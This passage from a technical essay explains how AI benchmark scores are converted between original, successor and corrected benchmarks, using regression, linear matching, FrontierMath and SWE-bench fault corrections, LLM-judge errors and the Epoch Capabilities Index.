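Converting a score by regression and then back by the reverse regression moves it toward the mean. The slope for predicting successor scores from original ones is $r\,\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, which is 0.75 here. Take a model that scores 47.5% on the successor, 20 points above the mean. Regression converts this to 83.6% on the original, and the reverse regression converts 83.6% back to 43.7%. The score's distance from the mean is now 16.2 points, which is 20 multiplied by $r^2$. Linear matching returns exactly 47.5%.

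An analyst could instead fit the reverse regression and solve it for $x$, but that gives a slope of $1.2/0.9 = 1.33$. The same eight models therefore put $b$ at 1.08 or 1.33, depending on which benchmark the analyst happens to put on the vertical axis. Holland traces the objection to 1922, when Edward Thorndike and Arthur Otis each argued that regression was an unsatisfactory way to find comparable scores. Taking logits first does not help, because a regression on logits shrinks the gaps between them in the same way.

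Linear matching has its own bias when one benchmark is noisier than the other. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Noise inflates a standard deviation, so if the successor is less reliable, $\sigma_y$ is too large relative to $\sigma_x$ and the fitted $b$ is too small. The corrected slope is

$$b_{\text{true}} = \frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_y}\sqrt{\frac{\text{rel}_x}{\text{rel}_y}}$$

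Suppose the original in the example has 300 tasks and the successor has 50. Treating the tasks as random draws gives reliabilities of roughly 0.99 and 0.89, which corrects the slope from 1.2 to about 1.26. This 5% error is smaller than the 10% from regression, but it also makes progress on the successor look slower. Hard benchmarks often have few tasks because good tasks are expensive to write, so this bias is probably common.

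### Choosing the paired models

For scores that roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the linear-matching slope, as a share of the slope, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - r^2}{n - 1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of paired models. With eight models and $r = 0.9$ this is 16%. An acceleration ratio of 1.2 that spans the change would be well within the noise. Getting the error down to 5% would take 77 models at the same correlation. Alternatively, eight models would nearly do it if the correlation were 0.99.

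The easiest way to raise the correlation is to choose models whose true scores are more spread out. If the noise stays the same and both benchmarks are equally reliable, doubling the spread cuts the 16% to about 9%, and halving the spread raises it to about 27%. Ten models released in the same few months can therefore be less useful than five that cover the whole overlap range.

It is better to spread the models evenly across the score range, with a few extra near any score that a threshold claim depends on. Putting half the models at each end would give the most precise slope for a straight line, but the analyst couldn't tell whether the relation is straight.

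Including models outside the overlap range can distort the conversion. Suppose the analyst adds two weak models that score 10% and 15% on the original and 0% on the successor. The linear-matching slope rises from 1.2 to 1.43, because the 5-point gap between the two models, and much of their distance from the other eight, doesn't show up on the successor. These two models add almost no information about how successor points convert, because they are too weak for the successor to measure.

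Developers stop offering old models, so by the time a successor benchmark is ready, the models that scored in the middle of the original's range may be gone. If Models 1 to 4 had disappeared, linear matching on the other four would give a slope of 0.61. That line is tolerable near the top of the original's range, where scores approach the maximum, but it converts a successor score of 10% to 60% on the original, when the full table suggests 40%. The logit conversion fitted to the same four models gives 37%. It comes this close partly because the invented scores follow a logit curve closely, which real scores may not do.

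Evaluators can avoid some of this loss. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain available after their developers stop offering them. Evaluators can test other models on draft tasks for the successor benchmark before those models are withdrawn. They can also keep each old model's result on every task instead of only its total score. If the successor later includes some of those tasks, the old results provide the shared-task data described above without rerunning the model.

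### The requirements for equating

A conversion can fit the paired models well without making the two benchmarks' scores interchangeable. Educational testers use the word "equating" only for conversions that do make scores interchangeable, and Dorans and Holland's *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000) sets out five requirements for it. A successor benchmark that is much harder than the original can meet some of them.

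| Requirement | Meaning | Can a harder successor meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same ability | Yes, if its tasks need the same skills |
| Equal reliability | Both tests are equally precise | Perhaps overall, but not at every level of capability |
| Symmetry | Converting back undoes the conversion | Yes, with any of the three matching methods |
| Equity | It makes no difference to a test-taker which test they take | Not near either end of the range |
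| Population invariance | Every group gives the same conversion | Only a check can tell |

Holland says that, in practice, meeting the same-construct and reliability requirements means building both tests to the same specifications. A successor to a mathematics benchmark might come close to meeting them if it used harder problems of the same type. A successor that added images or week-long projects would not meet them, however well the scores correlated, because a later model could improve at the new skills without improving at the old ones.

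Equity is the hardest requirement to meet when the successor is designed to be harder than the original. Suppose a weak model scores about 24% on the 300-task original and 5% on the 50-task successor. The standard errors are similar, about 2.5 points on the original and 3 on the successor. But at that level the logit conversion turns each successor point into nearly 4 original points, so the converted score has a standard error of about 12 points. A developer who wanted a fair measurement of this model would much prefer the original. For a model near the original's ceiling, the developer could easily prefer the successor, because three or four faulty tasks in the original might decide the model's rank.

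Testers disagree about how strictly to apply such requirements. Moses describes them as useful goals for designing tests that are unlikely to be met perfectly. On the last requirement, Holland contrasts John Flanagan's 1951 statement that comparability for all types of groups was "strictly and logically impossible" with William Angoff's 1971 view that a conversion should not depend on the people whose scores were used to derive it.

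Holland uses the term vertical scaling for tests that differ in difficulty by design, and his main example is a series of tests for successive school grades. He warns that a conversion between a fourth-grade and a fifth-grade reading test is likely to differ somewhat depending on whether the data come from fourth graders or fifth graders. An original benchmark and its harder successor are in much the same position, so a conversion fitted to last year's models may not match one fitted to next year's. Analysts can look for early signs of this by comparing conversions fitted to different groups of models scored on both benchmarks.

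## Replacing a benchmark with a corrected version of itself

A corrected version of a benchmark should be the easiest successor to match to the original, because most tasks are the same in both and the evaluator can keep the same prompt and compute budget. If no model could get credit for the faulty tasks, the evaluator can convert old scores without fitting anything. For example, if 40% of the original tasks were faulty, the highest possible score was 60%, and dividing every old score by 0.60 removes the effect. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath. But the method assumes that faulty tasks earn no credit, and on some benchmarks many of the faults raise scores.

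### The FrontierMath revision

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer. It gets one point if the answer is right, so random guessing earns almost nothing. Version 1 had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, scores exclude 12 problems published as examples, which leaves 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems.

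At the original release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, as Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported. Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but held back corrected scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly. Version 2 followed on 12 June, and the final count was higher still, at 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

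| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces Epoch's announcement that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar on version 2. Epoch also ran some notable older models on version 2, so some models have scores on both versions.

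Epoch AI lists the same prompt and the same limit of a million tokens per problem for both versions. But some version 1 scores come from a smaller limit, because when Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025, it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29% with the new limit. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of problems under the old one, so some of that gain was probably chance.

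### Dividing by the share of sound problems

The rule for old scores appears in the documentation of Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the rescaled scores. If a share $f$ of the original problems was faulty, a score of $x$ on the original becomes

$$y = \frac{x}{1-f}$$

Epoch puts $f$ at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. (The 19 faulty Tier 4 problems are 38% of all 50 but 40% of the 48 that count towards scores.) A score of 48% on the old Tier 4 therefore becomes 0.48/0.60 = 80%. In the notation of the earlier sections, the rule sets $a = 0$ and $b = 1 - f$ without using any paired models. If a model has scores on both versions, the index uses only the version 2 score.

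The rule makes predictions for the version 1 scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*:

| Model | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Converted | Tier 4, version 1 | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% | 92% | 39.6% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 91% | 35.4% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% | 88% | 38.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.6% | 84% | 27.1% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% | 77% | 22.9% | 38% |
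| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 65% | 16.7% | 28% |

Plotting version 2 scores against version 1 scores for the models Epoch ran on both would test these numbers. If the rule is right, the points should lie near a straight line through zero, with a slope of about 1.75 for Tiers 1–3 and 1.67 for Tier 4. The announcement that scores rose and rankings barely changed is much weaker support, because many other conversions would also raise scores and barely change rankings.

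GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% on Tier 4 is 19 of 48 problems. Under the rule, all 19 came from the 29 sound problems, which gives a corrected score of about 66%. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, made up of the 29 sound ones and 12 repaired ones. To score 66%, the model would also have to solve about 8 of the 12 repaired problems. The rule therefore works only if faulty problems earn no credit, faults are unrelated to difficulty, and repaired problems are as hard as the rest.

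The evidence is mixed on whether models earned credit for faulty problems. An error rate of 43% leaves about 165 sound problems among the 290 in Tiers 1–3. By October 2025, Epoch AI had counted 165 problems that some model had solved in at least one of 127 runs. If no faulty problem earned credit, models had by then solved practically every sound problem at least once, even though the best single run had scored only 29%. It seems more likely that some of the problems counted as solved were faulty. For example, a model can get credit for an ambiguous problem by choosing the reading its author intended.

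The Tier 4 count does not conflict with the rule. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that 20 of the 48 problems had ever been solved, fewer than the 29 sound ones.

Even a low success rate on faulty problems changes the conversion noticeably. If models solve faulty Tier 4 problems a quarter as often as sound ones, the true $b$ is 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70, and using 0.60 makes an acceleration ratio that spans the switch between versions 14% too low.

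The other two conditions matter only if their combined effect is that models solve the repaired problems more or less often than the sound ones. Errors could be more common in hard problems, because those are harder to check, though Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than Tiers 1–3. Correcting an answer key doesn't change a problem's difficulty, but adding a missing condition to the statement may make the problem easier or harder. Repaired problems make up about 42% of version 2 in Tiers 1–3 and 29% of the private problems in Tier 4. If a model's success rate on them is 20 percentage points lower than on the sound ones, its version 2 score will be below the converted score by about 8 points in Tiers 1–3 and 6 points in Tier 4.

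Even with these uncertainties, converting scores is much better than ignoring the faults. In October 2025 Epoch projected that the best score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. If the ceiling on version 1 was about 57%, no model could have scored 70% on it. But 70% on sound problems corresponds to only 40% on version 1, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50% before version 2 came out. The forecast was probably right on the corrected scale, even though it failed on the uncorrected one.

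The same article estimated that about 20% of the problems were sound but out of reach for the models of the time, after allowing for a 10% error rate. It also described ten unsolved problems that GPT-5 attempted 100 more times each without solving any. With an error rate of 43%, faulty problems probably explain much of the models' apparent limit.

### Faults that help the model

The first condition fails badly for SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose tasks come from the change histories of software projects. A model gets a description of a feature or repair and writes the code, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Epoch's rule would turn 80.3% into 0.803/0.70 = 115%.

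OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. That review identified 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and the review identified 249 as broken.

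"Broken" covers four kinds of fault. Some tests are too strict and reject working solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the description never mentions. Some descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. These three faults make a task harder to pass. The fourth, which OpenAI calls low-coverage tests, makes it easier, because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes.

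The low-coverage tests explain part of the gap between 80.3% and the implied ceiling, but not all of it:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if no broken task earns credit | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if only the other faults deny credit | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks that a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

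The last row assumes that the model passed every sound task, so the real number is probably higher. Models must therefore be passing some tasks with tests that are too strict or descriptions that are incomplete. A model can sometimes guess the expected name from the surrounding code, reproduce the original solution from its training data, or find that solution in the project's files. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A copied solution passes an overly strict test because it contains the details that the test requires.

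The auditors may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could solve. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, partly carried out with Claude. Lenient tests were among its most common findings. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The audit also found a task whose tests required incorrect behaviour. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which would place the ceiling between 76% and 85%. That range is compatible with 80.3%, but the only evidence for it is a short comment.

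An analyst who knows the two kinds of fault separately can allow for both. Let $h$ be the share of tasks that deny credit to good solutions and $e$ the share that every model passes. The success rate on the sound tasks is then

$$p = \frac{x - e}{1 - h - e}$$

This formula resembles the usual correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test. With the engineers' figures, $e$ is 9.4% and $h$ is 24.7%. It lowers the early score from 23.3% to 21%, whereas dividing by 0.70 raises it to 33%. The formula exaggerates the effect of lenient tests, since a weak model will fail some of those tasks too, but it shows that an overall fault rate is not enough to convert a score. It also fails at the top of the range, where it turns 80.3% into 108%, because models pass some of the tasks counted in $h$.

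### When auditors check only the failures

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that at least 59.4% of the tasks it audited were faulty. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Applying that rate to all 500 tasks would imply a maximum score of about 41%, but the best models were already scoring 80.9%.

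The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a reasonable estimate of the share of tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, because o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks and such faults can't be common among them. But the audit provides almost no information about lenient tests, which would mostly be among the tasks that o3 consistently passed and the audit didn't sample.

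If the 82 faulty tasks cap scores at 83.6%, the best score of 80.9% becomes 97% of the maximum. That is probably too high as well. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original solutions from memory.

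Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, and 31 of those are among the 82 faulty ones. It has solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%, but dividing its overall score of 80% by 0.836 gives 96%. An older model that had not seen the solutions might have passed none of the 82, and division would then give its correct score on the sound tasks. Dividing both models' scores by 0.836 would therefore exaggerate the progress between them. Leakage can change the conversion over time even when the tasks and tests stay the same.

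### Errors by automated judges

Grading can also be wrong, even when the tasks are sound. A program can compare FrontierMath's answers with the reference, but many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether the two match. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined errors in both the problems and the grading of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems.

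A mathematician reviewed every problem in Omni-MATH twice to produce Omni-MATH-2, which has 647 edited problems and 247 tagged as unsuitable for ordinary grading, for example because they lacked a figure or asked for a proof. Some of these faults made models lose credit. The judge marked GPT-5 wrong when it pointed out that a geometry problem had no figure. Another problem asked for the smallest positive integer that appeared nowhere in a particular contest round. GPT-5 received credit for giving the expected answer, although nobody could work it out without the contest papers.

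Ballon and colleagues then ran five models on the 4,181 untagged problems and graded the answers twice, once with the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, and once with GPT-5 mini. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about 4 points higher. Changing the judge also moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. Dividing every model's score by the same number cannot correct errors that differ this much between models.

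Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the problem and the reference answer were both correct. This is not its overall error rate, because the sample contained only disagreements. A common reason for its mistakes was failing to recognise that two expressions were equal, which becomes harder as the mathematics gets more difficult.

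In 14 disagreements, the problem or the reference answer was wrong, even though a mathematician had already cleaned the set. Such errors are likely to show up in disagreements, so 14% is not an estimate of the error rate across the whole benchmark. But a corrected benchmark may also have a ceiling below 100%, and an analyst who treats it as perfect will convert scores near the top incorrectly.

### Converting problem by problem

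Evaluators who have kept each model's answers can avoid much of this guesswork. Epoch AI did so on a small scale in January 2026, when it found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations gained a point. The other was in the problem statement, which meant the stored answers were to the wrong question. Epoch reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two configurations solved it. Each problem was worth about 2 percentage points when the record was 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

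For a larger revision, the evaluator can first recompute every old model's score using only the unchanged problems. Tier 4 has 29 of these in its private set. Any credit a model earned on the faulty problems then doesn't affect its score. If the model is still available, the evaluator only needs to run it on the 12 repaired problems to get a complete version 2 score.

If the model is no longer available, the analyst has to estimate how it would have done on the 12 repaired problems. Results from models that have taken version 2 can show how success on the repaired problems relates to success on the unchanged ones. This is the shared-task method from the previous section, with more than two thirds of the new test in common. The estimate still rests on few problems. A score of 19 out of 29 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a difference of one or two problems between old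 models is weak evidence of which was better.

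## Placing many benchmarks on one fitted capability scale

A trend that covers several years usually crosses more than one replacement. If an analyst converts each benchmark to its predecessor in turn, the errors build up. Five conversions, each with an independent 10% error in $b$, would have a combined error of about 22%. The analyst can instead place every model and benchmark on one scale and estimate all the positions together, so that any model with scores on two benchmarks helps to connect them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple way to do this, and Epoch AI uses a version of it for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

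### The formula

The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$\text{score}_{m,j} = \sigma\big(\alpha_j\,(C_m - D_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, a single number, and $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%, because the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero when the two are equal.

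The slope $\alpha_j$ controls how quickly the score rises around that point. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that ranges from easy tasks to very hard ones has a shallow slope. The function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0% and 100% and flattens the curve near both ends, where the benchmark can no longer tell models apart.

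Taking the logit of both sides turns the curve into a straight line, $\alpha_j(C_m - D_j)$. An original benchmark $x$ and a successor $y$ share the same $C_m$, so it drops out when one equation is substituted into the other:

$$\text{logit}(x) = \alpha_x\,(D_y - D_x) + \frac{\alpha_x}{\alpha_y}\,\text{logit}(y)$$

This is the same kind of conversion as linear matching after a logit transform. In the invented example with eight paired models, the fitted line had an intercept of 1.80 and a slope of 1.00, so the two benchmarks had equal slopes on the common scale and differed only in difficulty. With a common scale, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes are enough to convert scores between all 703 pairs of 38 benchmarks.

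Item response theory, long used in educational testing, describes how people answer individual questions with formulas like this one. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to whole benchmarks because only average scores are available for many of them. One drawback is that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it twice, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

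### Fixing the origin and the unit

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so whoever fits the scale has to choose both. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the product of slope and difference unchanged. In both cases, every expected score stays the same.

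Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 has 2.65. These numbers have meaning only relative to the scale, but an acceleration ratio is the same whichever benchmark sets the unit.

### How shared models connect the benchmarks

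If two groups of benchmarks had no models in common, each group would have its own zero and unit, and an analyst could shift or stretch one group's scale relative to the other's without making the fit to any score worse. Models with scores in both groups prevent this, as paired models do for two benchmarks. These models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, because one set of models can connect benchmark A to B and another can connect B to C.

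How well models connect two benchmarks depends on where their scores fall. Epoch AI published the scores used in an early edition of its index, including those for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems), and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. None of the listed models has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so any connection has to go through other benchmarks. Dozens of entries connect OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath, including GPT-5 at medium effort, which scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. But only five models connect GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME, and they scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME.

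These five show clearly that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder, but they are little help in comparing the two slopes, because all five are near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other. The full fit includes benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, such as MATH Level 5, that can connect the two curves better.

Ho and colleagues fitted a single capability scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 entries, so about four in five were missing. To keep enough overlap, they dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch ran some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but many scores came from outside sources whose prompts and software varied.

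The fitting is ordinary nonlinear least squares. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between expected and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates stable. Fixing the origin and unit of the scale leaves 253 numbers to estimate, about one for every five scores, and the fit takes seconds. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if fitted capabilities rise steadily over time, that trend was not built into the formula.

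The estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index applies the same formula to a growing collection of scores. The early edition covered 39 benchmarks and 147 models, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, such as from different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. It also rescales scores to account for random guessing and for known error rates, as with FrontierMath.

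The index includes both versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, but no model enters the fit with scores on both. This avoids counting the shared problems twice, but it means the index can link the two versions only through scores on other benchmarks, not directly through models tested on both.

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one in a report of 4 November 2026, listed on Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry*. A Bayesian fit produces a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope, rather than one best value. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the published index value is the mean of a model's distribution, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

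The Bayesian fit needs an assumption about how actual scores scatter around expected ones. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1, and first moves scores of exactly 0% or 100% to 0.1% or 99.9%. If the expected score is $\mu$, the standard deviation is

$$2 s_j\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $s_j$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. If $s_j$ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95%. A score near the ceiling is therefore more repeatable. It still says less about capability, because the curve is so flat there that a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in capability. Under this formula, one score at 95% locates a model less than half as precisely as one score at 50%. Least squares treats a 5-point miss the same everywhere, and the same calculation would make the difference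 more than fivefold.

For the same reason, Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Four scores of 98% would show that a model is strong but put almost no upper limit on its capability. Epoch keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including the extreme ones.

Capabilities and difficulties have wide, flat priors, so a broad range of values is equally likely before the scores are used. The slopes share a prior whose spread is estimated from the data. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope closer to the typical one, which protects the scale from a wild estimate but could make the slope less accurate if the benchmark really is unusual. Epoch sets a provisional origin and unit by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1.

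The last step converts these provisional values to the published scale, using two models as anchors:

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. It separately rescales each of the thousands of sets of values it samples from the fitted distribution to match these two scores, so the two anchors have no uncertainty. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

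The least-squares editions used the same anchors. Their intervals came from refitting resampled data and widen with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-5.1 is at 149.6, with a 90% interval 2.3 points wide. LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model from early 2023, is at 109.7, with an interval 12.5 points wide.

### Converting a score from one benchmark to another

Epoch gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21.

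| Index value of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Converting a WeirdML score of 59% to an ARC-AGI score starts with finding the capability that would produce it. The logit of 0.59 is 0.364, and dividing by WeirdML's slope gives $0.364/0.08 = 4.55$, so the model's capability is 4.55 points above the benchmark's difficulty, at about 150. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so the same distance gives a logit of $0.21 \times 4.55 = 0.955$ and a score of $\sigma(0.955)$, or 72%. Because the two benchmarks have equal difficulties, any WeirdML score can be converted by multiplying its logit by $0.21/0.08$, or about 2.6.

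ARC-AGI looks harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 on the index and easier for a model at 150. The same progress would also look different on the two benchmarks, because going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best model improves by 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

Converting from a shallow benchmark to a steep one magnifies errors. An uncertainty range of 56% to 62% on WeirdML, for example, becomes 65% to 78% on ARC-AGI. A model's index value is a better starting point than a single score because it draws on at least four informative scores.

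Even a precise index value gives only an expected score. The formula does not allow for specialisation, though some companies' models do consistently better on one kind of benchmark than another. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, expected scores accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, which supports using one number for capability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. The agreement is partly due to later models tending to be better at everything, so benchmarks could correlate highly across three years of releases but agree much less on models released in the same month. For a long trend, agreement across years matters more.

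### Why past scores still move

Fixing the capabilities of two models sets the scale's origin and unit, but the estimates for every other model can still change when new scores arrive. A new benchmark can change the fitted difficulties and slopes of old ones, and a model's estimated capability then changes even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI warns readers of the index about such shifts and says it may also revisit the anchors.

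New data about the anchor models can change every other model's score. Suppose the provisional capabilities are 1 for an old model, 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3 for GPT-5. The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are fixed 20 index points apart, so one provisional unit is worth 20 points and the old model scores 110. If new benchmarks then reduce the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.9, the gap of 0.9 still has to equal 20 points. Each unit is now worth 22.2 points, so the old model drops to 107.8 and a later model at 3.5 rises from 160 to 163.3. Both scores change even though the two models are the same distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in provisional units as before.

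Two editions of the index show shifts of about this size:

| Model | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 |
| Falcon-180B | 114.0 | 111.7 | −2.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

LLaMA-65B, Falcon-180B and GPT-4.5 all moved 11% to 18% farther from 130. A narrower gap between the anchors would produce this pattern. But GPT-4 moved closer to 130, so a change of unit can't fully explain the shifts.

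Between these editions, Epoch also changed how it treats reasoning effort. The earlier edition scored each effort setting separately and used GPT-5 at medium effort as an anchor, while the later one combines the best scores from all settings. By itself, a stronger GPT-5 would widen the gap between the anchors and pull other models towards 130, but three of the four moved away from it.

All the values in a trend therefore have to come from the same edition. The gap between LLaMA-65B and GPT-4.5 is 24.8 points in the early edition and 27.9 in the later one. An analyst who took LLaMA-65B's score from the early edition and GPT-4.5's from the later one would get a gap of 25.9, which is wrong on both scales.

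The anchors also fix part of the trend. Both were the highest-scoring models when they were released, 413 days apart, so the frontier always rises by 20 points between those dates, or 17.7 points a year. If new data showed that progress in that period was faster than Epoch had thought, its published rate would stay at 17.7 and the rates before and after it would fall. Comparing the rates of two periods within one edition still works, because the unit cancels.

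### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks

A different set of benchmarks would give a different scale. To see how much this matters, Ho and colleagues dropped a random share of the benchmarks, refitted everything, and measured how fast the best models improved, repeating this 100 times. Their main analysis uses data from 2023 onward, but they also extended the data back to 2019.

| Fit | Trend slope, in capability units a year | 95% range |
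|---|---|---|
| Main fit | 0.55 | 0.45–0.67 |
| 100 random subsets of benchmarks | 0.54 (median) | 0.43–0.64 |
| Data from 2019 onwards | 0.42 | 0.37–0.46 |

On the index scale, the main slope is about 13 points a year. The subsets show that this slope doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks. But all the subsets come from the same collection, which Ho and colleagues describe as probably skewed towards mathematics and reasoning, so a fault common to the collection would affect nearly every subset. The start date affected the slope more than the choice of subset did. The average is lower over a longer period, which is consistent with progress having sped up, although the early data are also sparse.

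Other variations changed little. Requiring more or less overlap between models left most capabilities about the same, though less overlap produced more outliers. Setting the unit with a benchmark other than WinoGrande also had a small effect. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements than on benchmarks that none of them report. This difference is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks fairly often produced differences that large.

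These checks cover a single slope over the whole period, but an acceleration ratio depends on two slopes. If dropping a benchmark stretches the entire scale, both slopes change by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. If it stretches only the part of the scale where recent models are, the ratio changes, which can happen even when the overall slope is stable.

### Testing for an acceleration

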